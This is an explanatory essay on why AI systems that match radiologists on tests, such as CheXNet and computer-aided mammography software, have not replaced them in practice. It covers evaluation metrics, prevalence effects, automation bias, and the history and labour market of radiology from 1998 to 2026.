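# Why AI that matches professionals on tests has often not replaced them at work

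## What matching a professional on a test means, and what replacing one would mean

Developers of artificial intelligence often compare their systems with professionals by giving both the same questions, images or assignments and scoring the answers. In a growing number of occupations, the systems now score at least as well as the professionals, and many people have predicted from those scores that professionals will lose their jobs. Radiology, the branch of medicine that interprets X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, has the longest record for checking such predictions.

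*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported that a neural network trained at Stanford University beat the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Companies have since released models that cover hundreds of diseases and outscore radiologists on tests, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Yet US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and figures from the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026) add up to 1,239 for 2026. US radiologists' average pay rose about 9% to $571,000 in 2025, according to a survey described in Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*.

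The 2.6% rise in radiology posts equals the rise across all medical specialties, according to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026). The pay rise is more unusual, since physicians as a whole gained about 3%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*, but only about 177 radiologists answered that survey. Still, neither figure looks like a sign that software is replacing radiologists.

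### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. A system reaches parity when it scores at least as well as a sample of professionals on the same benchmark. Capability evaluation is a broader term for any test of what an AI system can do. Developers and governments often run such tests to judge a system's likely uses or dangers.

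Whether AI matches professionals on a test depends on which professionals took it and how the researchers scored it. Researchers tested the CheXNet software on 420 X-rays against four radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience. The researchers had no independently confirmed diagnoses for these images, so they scored each reader by agreement with the other readers. CheXNet scored 0.435, above the radiologists' average of 0.387 but just below the best radiologist's 0.442.

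The scoring rule can matter even more. RadLE 2.0 is a benchmark of 200 radiology cases from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. Its authors gave it to a panel of radiologists and 16 AI models, as The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes. On the plain number of correct diagnoses, the best model came close to the radiologists. The main score also takes confidence into account: a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. By that rule the radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model 758. (The radiologists' own score, under half the maximum, suggests how hard the cases were.)

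Medical studies mostly use measures that need a table of counts. Suppose that software examines 1,000 chest X-rays, and that 50 of the patients have pneumonia:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the X-ray | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Software clears the X-ray | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Even with both at 90%, only 45 of the 140 people flagged have the condition, about 32%, because people without it far outnumber those with it.

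CheXNet's scores use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (that 32%) and sensitivity. In the table, F1 is 0.47. If half of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia and the software kept the same sensitivity and specificity, F1 would be 0.90. So a low F1 can result from a rare disease, or from readers who disagree about the diagnosis, as much as from a poor detector.

Most such software produces a probability for each image, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it flags the image. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. CheXNet's AUC for pneumonia, measured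 on a larger set of images, was 0.768. A model with that AUC would rank 36,480 of the 47,500 pairs correctly. More recently, *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reported an AUC of 0.89 for a prostate cancer model in external validation, meaning a test on data from places that supplied none of its training data. A clinic that buys such a model still has to choose a cut-off, and the AUC doesn't show which one to use.

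### Tasks, hours and jobs

Substitution means AI doing work that an employer would otherwise pay people to do. One can measure it by tasks handed over to AI, hours saved or jobs lost, and these measures can diverge.

A hypothetical clinic has ten radiologists who each work 40 hours a week, 400 hours in all. They spend 150 of those hours interpreting images, including 40 on chest X-rays. The other 250 go to supervising scans, performing procedures, teaching, and talking with patients and other doctors. The clinic buys software that reads every chest X-ray and issues the report itself when it finds nothing wrong. A radiologist checks the X-rays it flags, which takes 10 hours a week. The clinic has handed over a task and saved 30 hours a week.

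The 30 hours saved each week add up to three quarters of one post, but each of the ten radiologists saves only three, so nobody's whole job disappears. Results also come back the same day now, so local doctors order more X-rays, and some of the flagged ones lead to CT scans that a radiologist has to read. If this adds 30 hours of work a week, the clinic still needs all ten radiologists. With equally accurate software but no increase in scans, the manager could have left most of a post empty at the next retirement.

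In hospitals, handing a task to AI may not save any time. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who co-wrote the CheXNet paper, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check every detection to find the false ones.

*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026), written by two radiologists and a manager at the scanner maker GE HealthCare, cites two breast-screening trials in which AI cut human reading of the images by 44% and 46% with equivalent diagnostic performance. In both trials, a radiologist remained accountable for the results. The paper concludes that neither trial settles the question of headcount, because a health service can use the saved hours to cut costs or to see more patients.

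Lee (2026), in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, points out that time savings on a task can appear quickly, while employers take longer to redesign their organisations and workers take longer to retrain. Lee also warns against adding up the tasks that AI can do and treating the sum as a measure of an occupation's risk. That method can predict too much displacement in some jobs and miss how others will change.

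### From a score to a lost job

Software that matches professionals on a benchmark will replace them only if six conditions hold. The test has to resemble the work. The software has to be as accurate where it is used as it was on the test. The people who receive its output have to act on it well. The law and insurers have to allow it to do the work. The task has to make up a large part of the job. Finally, demand for the work must not grow enough to fill the time saved.

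The CheXNet paper lists ways in which its test differed from practice. The software and the radiologists saw only frontal X-rays, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view, and neither had the patient's history. The magazine Works in Progress adds that training datasets tend to exclude blurred images and ambiguous diagnoses, which skews a model's performance towards easy cases. Test scores can also be poor guides to how well people perform in practice. The magazine cites a study of 27 mammogram readers in which accuracy on a test set had essentially no correlation with accuracy on live patients.

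Results from a realistic test at one hospital may still not hold at another, because scanners, patients and record-keeping differ. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from elsewhere, according to the same article.

Someone also has to use the AI's output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used software in ordinary practice to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Follow-up imaging was more likely to confirm their judgment when they overruled a negative than when they overruled a positive. This suggests that they were better at spotting the software's misses than its false alarms, and that they dismissed some correct warnings. The effect of AI also varies widely between radiologists. Beger and colleagues cite an experiment with 140 radiologists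 in which some did meaningfully worse with AI than without it, and neither experience nor subspecialty predicted which ones.

A high test score does not change the rules on who must do the work. In the United States, the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician performs the final read (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Some malpractice insurers do not cover any diagnosis that software makes on its own. Under such rules, a hospital with perfect software would still have to pay a doctor to look at the scan.

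The remaining two conditions, the task's share of the job and the growth of demand, lend themselves to arithmetic. Let *s* be the share of working hours that the task takes, *c* the fraction of those hours that the software removes, and *g* the growth in the volume of work. The hours that the employer needs, as a fraction of the old total, are then

(1 − *sc*) × (1 + *g*).

This is below 1 only if *g* is smaller than *sc* / (1 − *sc*).

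Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, which found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software removed 44% of that time, the lower of the two trial figures, total hours would fall by about 16%, and a 19% increase in workload would bring them back to where they started. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

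The 36% share is open to dispute. A reader of the article commented that the study's working day included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, and thought that a typical diagnostic radiologist probably spends most of the day on images. If the share were 60%, the workload would have to grow by 36% to offset the time the software saves. The formula also assumes that the rest of the job grows at the same rate as the number of scans. If it grows more slowly, demand for scans has to grow by more.

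Demand also grows for reasons other than software. Americans have been getting older and more of them have health insurance, so caseloads would probably have risen anyway. How much software adds to demand depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use of a service rises when its price or waiting time falls by one percent.

Each episode since the 1990s has tested one or more of these conditions. Computer-aided mammography, which US regulators approved in 1998, tested whether good trial results carry over to clinics and how doctors respond to a machine's prompts. Hospitals that tried other hospitals' deep-learning models after 2018 tested whether the models were accurate at a new site. Software that works without a doctor tests whether the law and insurers will accept it, and the job market for radiologists tests whether demand for their work holds up. The office-work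 experiments of 2025 and 2026 measure how much of a job a set of well-defined tasks covers.

### Whether the chain describes only a delay

Some people close to the field would accept most of this and say it explains why replacement is late. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton forecast that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He has since said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Pranav Rajpurkar, CheXNet's lead author, expects the turning point to come when AI can competently manage the range of tasks a senior resident (a doctor late in specialist training) handles. "We're not there yet," Rajpurkar said in a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America. Two of the three scenarios from Beger and colleagues have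 fewer radiologists in 2035, though in Beger's own scenario regulation and payment rules slow the change and make that year "a direction rather than a deadline".

The arithmetic partly supports this view. When software removes 16% of the hours in a job, the workload has to grow by 19% to keep total hours the same. When it removes half, the workload has to double, and when it removes 90%, the workload has to grow tenfold. It is hard to imagine patients needing ten times as many scans. The conditions may also stop holding at the same time. A system with a senior resident's full range of skills would cover far more of the job than a pneumonia detector does, and would give hospitals a much stronger reason to press for changes to payment and liability rules.

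But better models alone can't remove every obstacle. Works in Progress names the need to counsel patients, carry malpractice risk and win regulators' approval. A forecast without a date is also of limited use to anyone who has to plan. A medical student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 gave up a specialty that takes five or six years to train for. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a recruiter's count of 7,469 open job postings in that specialty in May 2026. For a student who starts in 2026 and expects to work into the 2060s, whether AI eventually replaces the job may matter more than when.

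## 1998 to 2018: computer-aided mammography does well in trials and poorly in clinics

Radiologists first used image-reading software on a large scale in mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast. Screening programmes examine women who have no symptoms, and fewer than one in a hundred of them has cancer. A radiologist looks at two views of each breast and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Radiologists miss some visible tumours, so in the 1990s developers wrote computer-aided detection (CAD) software to catch them. The software marks areas that might be abnormal but doesn't show how likely they are to be cancer. The radiologist is supposed to read the mammogram as usual and then check the marked areas before deciding.

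Clinics in several of the studies below used a product called R2 ImageChecker. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that in an early evaluation the product marked about 90% of cancers, but also placed an average of two marks on each woman's images. Nearly all women in a screening programme are healthy, so nearly all the marks a radiologist sees there are false alarms.

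### Approval, payment and spread

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography in 1998. The supporting studies used test sets, which are mammograms from women whose diagnosis the researchers already know. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* later used the same method. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer had emerged after a screening found nothing. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32% of their readings of these 31 mammograms without CAD and in 42% with it. Seventeen of the nineteen improved. With CAD, all nineteen also recalled more of the healthy women, 24% on average instead of 17%.

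Few clinics bought the software at first. Medicare began to pay for it in 2001, which earned radiologists who used CAD an extra $7 per screening mammogram, according to Works in Progress. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* puts early adoption at under 5% and credits the payment with the steep rise that followed. CAD was soon used on about 74% of US mammograms. Works in Progress gives that figure for 2010, and the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* gives it for 2008. Most American clinics therefore had the software within about a decade of its approval, before anyone had good evidence of how it affected patients.

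Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. By then two large studies had compared mammography with and without CAD in ordinary clinics.

### What happened in the clinics

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first of them, which appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2007. His team collected 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare each one's results before and after. They also linked the mammograms to cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

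The second study, led by Constance Lehman, appeared in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2015. It covered 271 radiologists at 66 facilities from 2003 to 2009, when clinics were moving from film to digital images. The radiologists read 495,818 digital mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it.

| | Seven facilities, before CAD | Same facilities, after CAD | 66 facilities, without CAD | 66 facilities, with CAD |
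|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled, per 100 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, radiologists using CAD recalled many more women and ordered 20% more biopsies (tissue samples), yet found almost the same number of cancers per thousand women. The AUC was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early and often slow-growing form confined to the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health, gives the researchers' estimate that for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, clinics falsely recalled 156 others and performed 14 unnecessary biopsies.

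The evidence on missed cancers is weaker than the evidence on false alarms. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD in Fenton's study had cancer, so the rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0% could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that a proper test would need about 750,000 mammograms. The facilities also chose whether to buy the software, and something else may have changed at the seven that bought it.

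Later studies found less harm. In an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres up to 2006, summarised by NEJM Clinician, specificity at the centres that adopted CAD fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change. Lehman's study found neither extra false alarms nor any sign of a benefit. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change this result, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain it.

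A more worrying result in Lehman's study came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, a comparison that removes most of the differences between doctors. Their sensitivity was 89.6% without the software and 83.3% with it. Lehman's team advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup, and clinics might have used CAD on the harder cases. The team also estimated that CAD was adding more than $400 million a year to US health spending and questioned whether insurers should keep paying for it.

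### CAD against a second reader

In American clinics a radiologist still read every mammogram, so CAD could at best make that reading more accurate. British screening centres usually have two people read each mammogram, so software good enough to replace one of them would have halved the number of readings people had to do.

*Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled ten clinical studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) and seventeen of double reading. Double reading, with arbitration when the two readers disagreed, raised the odds of finding a cancer by between 2% and 15% and lowered the odds of a recall by between 4% and 8%. Without arbitration, a second reader tends to increase recalls. CAD raised the odds of a recall by between 9% and 12%, and its effect on the odds of finding a cancer was between a 4% fall and a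 13% rise, which is compatible with no effect. Recall results varied a lot between studies of either method, but Taylor and Potts still saw strong grounds for preferring a second human reader.

A large British trial published the same year was more favorable to CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested whether one reader with CAD could match two, randomly assigning 31,057 women in routine screening. Yee reported in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* that the single reader with CAD performed comparably. If two readers find more cancers than one, as the pooled studies suggest, the software must have helped the single reader in this trial. Random assignment also makes the trial's design stronger than Fenton's before-and-after comparison. CAD's clinical record is therefore poor overall but not uniformly so,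 and its best result came where the software had a defined job to take over.

### The same accuracy with fewer cancers

Part of the gap between results on test sets and in clinics comes from the difference in how common cancer is. Suppose a reader, human or machine, has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The table shows this reader's results for 10,000 women in a test set where half have cancer, and for 10,000 in a screening programme where 6 in 1,000 do.

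| | Test set | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 5,000 | 60 |
| Women with cancer whom the reader flags | 4,250 | 51 |
| Healthy women whom the reader flags | 500 | 994 |
| Share of flagged women who have cancer | 89% | 5% |

The reader is equally accurate in both columns, but about 90% of its flags are correct in the test set, compared with about 5% in the screening programme.

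In the experiment with nineteen radiologists, CAD led them to catch cancer in 58 more readings and to recall a healthy woman in 118 more. Many doctors would accept that ratio of about two false recalls for each extra cancer. If the software changed sensitivity and specificity by the same amounts in a programme where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, there would be about 117 false recalls for each extra cancer, which is not far from the 156 that Fenton's team estimated. The comparison is rough, since the experiment used cancers that an earlier reader had missed, but it suggests that the test-set result and the clinic result were more consistent than they appeared. Someone could have predicted much of the problem in 1998 by redoing the calculation with a realistic cancer rate.

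Radiologists may also read mammograms differently when cancer is rare. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 100 mammograms with cancer into a clinic's normal work. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of cases there had cancer. Six radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When the same mammograms appeared in a test set where half the cases were cancers, the radiologists missed 12%. The researchers attributed the difference to the rarity of cancer in the clinic, although the two settings differed in other ways.

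### When the software marks nothing

A British trial was meant to show whether less qualified staff with CAD could take over from a radiologist as second reader. In the trial, 50 film readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, by Taylor, Champness and colleagues, reports no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between the two conditions.

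An average effect of zero can result from gains on some cases and losses on others. The City group wanted to know what readers did when the software failed, but the trial contained only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed. So Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, and in 20 of those the software had either marked nothing or marked only the wrong place. They otherwise kept the set as similar as possible to the earlier ones, so that readers would not notice how often the software was failing. Twenty readers from the original trial then read the cases with CAD and were told to study the films in the usual way.

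Readers using CAD recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. This was lower than the researchers had expected, so they gave the same films to 19 other readers without CAD to find out whether the software had misled the first group or the cancers were hard to see. The second group caught 68%, according to Works in Progress. The gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark, which suggests that many readers took an unmarked film to be clear. "We found that the computer was biasing people's decisions," Alberdi said of this work, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

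Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to take its lack of output as reassurance, when one's own judgement would have been better. Some reliance on the software is sensible, because if it marks most cancers, an unmarked area is a little less likely to be one. But reliance does harm when it leads a reader to drop a suspicion that would otherwise have led to a recall. Automation bias also occurs outside mammography. Works in Progress cites a 2011 review in which clinicians who received incorrect guidance from a computer were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those who received none.

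One weakness of the London experiment is that the researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. However, twelve of the twenty readers with CAD were radiologists, against six of the nineteen without it, which should have favoured the readers with CAD. A more serious weakness is that the software missed two thirds of the cancers, about twice the rate in the original trial. With software that fails less often, readers would miss fewer cancers this way, and its correct marks might make up for those they did miss. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about what happens to the cancers that software misses than about CAD's overall effect.

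It was also a laboratory study, so its readers deferred to the software in an experiment. Works in Progress nevertheless uses it to argue that doctors defer to software in the clinic in a way that they do not in experiments. Lehman's 107 radiologists are the better evidence on clinics. Their sensitivity was lower with CAD, which is what automation bias would produce, although the study did not record which cancers the software had marked.

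### Doctors' own scores on tests and in practice

If people conclude that AI can match professionals at work because it matches them on tests, they assume that professionals' test scores reflect how good they are at their jobs. The study of 27 mammogram readers from the previous section checked this assumption directly. *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques* (Rutter, 1999) gives the details.

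All 27 readers worked for the same American health plan. Each read a test set of 113 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer, and the researchers compared each reader's results with that reader's clinical work from 1990 to 1994. The films were different in the two settings, although Works in Progress describes them as the same. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how readily a reader recalls women in general and how well the reader tells women with cancer from women without it. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the two. The correlation between test and clinic was −0.03 for how well readers told the women apart, which is what most people mean by accuracy. The correlation for specificity was a moderate 0.41, but this seemed to be mostly because some readers recalled women more readily than others did in both settings.

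The study can't establish that the true correlation is zero, because the 95% interval runs from −0.48 to 0.45 and a moderate correlation is quite possible. Readers saw an average of only 15 cancers each in four years of clinical work. One reader saw a single cancer and caught it, for a clinical sensitivity of 100%. In the clinic, readers could also use ultrasound and magnified views, which they didn't have in the test.

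Miglioretti and colleagues repeated the exercise with 83 radiologists and five test sets. Over all the sets, the correlation between test and clinic was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither differed significantly from zero. The correlations were close to zero when 30 of about 110 cases were cancers, but the correlation for sensitivity reached 0.46 when only 15 were cancers and many of those were hard to see. Two smaller studies by other groups, cited in the paper, found correlations between about 0.3 and 0.6 on some measures. Test scores therefore probably predict a radiologist's clinical performance only weakly, and tests with many cancers, which researchers find convenient, seem to predict it least well.

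This weakens some claims of parity more than others. When Miglioretti and colleagues compared results on the same mammograms, the test-takers' average sensitivity was about the same as that of the original clinical readings (mostly by other doctors), and their specificity was somewhat higher. So a test may give a fair idea of how a group of radiologists performs on a set of images even if it ranks the individuals badly. On this evidence, it is safer to claim that software matched the average radiologist than that it beat the best one. For example, the one radiologist of four who outscored CheXNet on pneumonia may not have been the best of the four in clinical practice.

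### Whether the failure was only a matter of weak software

Defenders of newer AI can argue, with good reason, that CAD was a poor product whose faults better software could remove, and that its failure is therefore weak evidence about its successors. In the set of cases that Alberdi and colleagues used, the software had a specificity of 27%, so it put at least one mark on the images of almost three quarters of the healthy women. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography*, the British assessment of CAD, suggested that the prompts failed to help because of this low specificity, because the software was poor at finding subtle cancers, and because a prompt could not help a reader decide what a suspicious area was.

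Lehman's team optimistically assumed that CAD improved sensitivity by 20%, enough to find one more cancer in every 1,000 women. Even then, a radiologist would have to look at and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to benefit from that one useful mark. Radiologists would probably not pay full attention to every mark under those conditions.

Software has improved a great deal since. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, measured a sensitivity of 84.7% and a specificity of 91.5% for an AI-based program. The sensitivity is no better than the roughly 90% from the early evaluation of ImageChecker, but the specificity is far above the old software's 27%. All 204 women had breast cancer, so the study can't show how often the program would flag healthy women at screening. The breast-screening trials that have cut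 human reading by more than 40% are stronger evidence that the newer software is different.

Better software doesn't remove the other two causes, however. Park's figures are close to those in the prevalence table, where 19 of every 20 flagged women are healthy. This doesn't necessarily rule the software out, since Fenton's radiologists did no better before they had CAD, when only 4.1% of the women they recalled had cancer. But developers have to compare software and radiologists on women like those who come to be screened. If half the women in a test set have cancer, a clinic can learn almost nothing from a high share of correct flags.

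Automation bias could increase or decrease as software improves. A program that misses fewer cancers will falsely reassure doctors less often, but doctors who rarely find an error have less reason to check its work. Later experiments with doctors and newer AI address this question.

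## 2016 to 2018: deep learning matches specialists and their replacement is forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, made the best-known forecast about radiologists' future on 27 October 2016, when Medicare was still paying them to use CAD. He was speaking at a conference that Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, held at the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. *Is the singularity near* quotes him as saying, "People should stop training radiologists now." He argued that software would overtake radiologists by gaining far more experience than they could, and that it was "completely obvious that within 5 years deep learning is going to do better". He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

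Deep learning means training a neural network on many labelled examples, so nobody has to write down what the software should look for. Joshua Gans, an economist who was at the conference, recalls that the other AI researchers on stage did not object to Hinton's statement.

Gans separates Hinton's forecast about software from his advice about training, and argues that only the forecast was within his expertise. The advice follows only if reading images is most of a radiologist's job, hospitals are free to hand it over, and the supply of radiologists is already sufficient. Hinton mentioned only the supply. (He later said he had been talking purely about image analysis, according to AuntMinnie.)

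Given those assumptions, Hinton's timing made sense. An American radiologist spends four years in medical school, one in general medicine, four in radiology residency, and one or two in a subspecialty. A student who started medical school in 2016 would have finished training in about 2026, at the end of Hinton's ten years. A trainee radiologist who was at college in 2016 wrote in The New Republic that at least a few people they knew had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

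Hinton repeated the forecast to the New Yorker the following year (Mukherjee, *AI versus MD*, 2017). Others in the field disagreed from the start. A month after the Toronto conference, Keith Dreyer, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told the profession's largest annual meeting that AI would strengthen radiologists' work and not make them obsolete (RSNA, *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology*, 2016).

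### How CheXNet beat the average radiologist

On 17 November 2017 Andrew Ng, who led the Stanford group behind CheXNet, tweeted, "Should radiologists be worried about their jobs?" He added that the group could now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists, according to the magazine Practical Patient Care.

The claim rested on a reader study, an experiment in which doctors and software interpret the same selected images and researchers score both against a reference answer. The training images came from ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients that the US National Institutes of Health had just released. A program had labelled the images by searching the written radiology reports for mentions of 14 conditions, without doctors labelling each image. The Stanford team counted an X-ray as showing pneumonia if the program had listed it. The team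 trained the network on 98,637 images and used another 6,351 to choose between versions of it. No patient's X-rays appeared in both the training and test images, so the network couldn't do well on the test by recognising a patient.

The network had already been trained to classify everyday photographs. It took each X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and produced a probability *p* of pneumonia. Training adjusted the network to reduce a penalty of −*w*₊ log *p* for an image labelled as pneumonia and −*w*₋ log(1 − *p*) for any other image, where *w*₊ is the share of training images without the pneumonia label and *w*₋ is the share with it. If 1% of the images had the label, a mistake on one of them would count 99 times as much as an equally bad mistake on any other image. Without the weights, the network could have kept its penalty low by giving almost every image a low probability.

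Four Stanford radiologists, one of them a chest specialist, then marked which of the 14 conditions they saw in each of the 420 test images. They worked independently and knew nothing about the patients or how common each condition was. In an early version of the paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and CheXNet against the majority vote of each possible group of three. They plotted CheXNet's sensitivity and specificity at every cut-off, and all four radiologists' results fell below the curve.

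The CheXNet team later revised that result. In *Will the computer see you now*, Gichoya and Borstelmann summarise an online discussion in January 2018 between the team and its critics. They report that the scoring had been unfair to the radiologists until the team corrected it in the latest version of the paper. The corrected scores are the F1 scores given earlier, which measure each reader's agreement with the others. CheXNet still beat the radiologists' average, by 0.048, but the chest specialist now scored higher than CheXNet. Gichoya and Borstelmann concluded that CheXNet seemed about as good as an expert and better than less specialised readers.

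Scores based on agreement are hard to interpret. If doctors each judge 80% of X-rays correctly and make their mistakes independently, two of them will agree on 68% of the images, because both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Software that never made a mistake would agree with each doctor only 80% of the time. If the doctors shared a mistaken habit, software that copied it would score better than software that didn't. CheXNet's result therefore shows that it agreed with a few Stanford radiologists somewhat more than they agreed with one another. The test couldn't establish whether it was also better at finding pneumonia.

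The team's next study had a better design. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared a successor called CheXNeXt with nine radiologists, three of them still in training. The reference answer was the majority vote of three other radiologists, all chest specialists. For pneumonia, the AUC was 0.851 for the software and 0.823 for the radiologists. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.087 to 0.125, so either side could have been clearly better. Across all 14 conditions, the software was significantly better on one and worse on three, with no significant difference on the other ten. Its worst result was for emphysema, a form of lung damage, where its AUC was 0.704 and the radiologists' was 0.911. The software labelled the 420 images in a minute and a half, while the radiologists took four hours on average.

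This is still an impressive result for software that was about a year old, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in Ng's tweet.

### Better evidence from photographs of the eye

A Google study published a month after Hinton's talk supported the forecast better than CheXNet did. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The network had to identify patients whose disease was serious enough for referral to a specialist.

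Fifty-four ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded the 128,175 training photographs, each of which received three to seven grades. The researchers then tested the network on 9,963 photographs from American screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals that had supplied no training data. They didn't add extra cases of disease to either set. Among the readable American photographs, 7.8% showed disease that needed referral. The reference answer was the majority decision of eight ophthalmologists for the American photographs and seven for the French ones. A large panel was useful because all eight agreed on only about a fifth of the American photographs that needed referral.

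The AUC was 0.99 in both sets. The researchers also reported results at two cut-offs that they had chosen beforehand, one to avoid false alarms and one to catch as much disease as possible. For the American photographs these were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Readable photographs, fewer false alarms | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Readable photographs, more disease caught | 97.5% | 93.4% |
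| All photographs, fewer false alarms | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| All photographs, more disease caught | 96.7% | 84.0% |

The main result left out 1,158 photographs that the panel had judged not fully readable, about 12% of the total. A clinic can't ignore those patients, so the lower half of the table counts each of these photographs as a reason for referral. At the cut-off meant for screening, this raises the share of people referred needlessly from 6.6% to 16%. The lower half is more useful to a clinic estimating how many patients it will have to refer.

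Some of the experts who set the study's reference answer had also graded training images, so the network may have learned their particular habits. Gulshan and colleagues called for a further test with independent experts and wrote that the software was "not a replacement for a comprehensive eye examination".

### Which handicaps were fair

A reader study usually tests whether software can find a particular condition in a particular kind of image as well as a doctor who has only that image. Some arrangements that look unfair to the doctors are legitimate in a test that narrow.

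Testing one condition at a time is reasonable if the product is meant to detect one condition. But a radiologist has to notice whatever is in the image, and Works in Progress estimates that covering even a modest part of a day's work would take dozens of single-purpose models. The retinopathy software could also miss any eye disease it wasn't trained to find.

Withholding the patient's history and earlier scans was also fair in the narrow sense that neither side had them. Rajpurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that their restrictions probably led to conservative estimates for the software as well as for the doctors. That may be true of some restrictions, such as the missing side view, which a later version of the software could use. But the software in these studies took in only an image, so only the doctors could have benefited from a patient's history. This matters especially for pneumonia,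 which doctors diagnose partly from fever and cough. Ng had used the word "diagnose" in his tweet, but Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist who reviewed CheXNet, noted that the paper had been careful to claim only detection on X-rays, according to Practical Patient Care.

Leaving out unreadable images is acceptable if the software can recognise them and pass them to a person, and if the researchers report how often that happens. Google's network was trained to judge readability, and the study gave both sets of results. Leaving out cases because experts disagree about them is harder to justify, since those are often the cases where a doctor most wants a second opinion.

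The reference answer is the weakest part of the CheXNet study. When no laboratory result or later scan is available, a vote among doctors may be the best answer researchers can get, but it can show only that software agrees with specialists, not that it finds disease they miss. The four doctors who provided CheXNet's reference answers also came from one university and were the same doctors the software was compared with.

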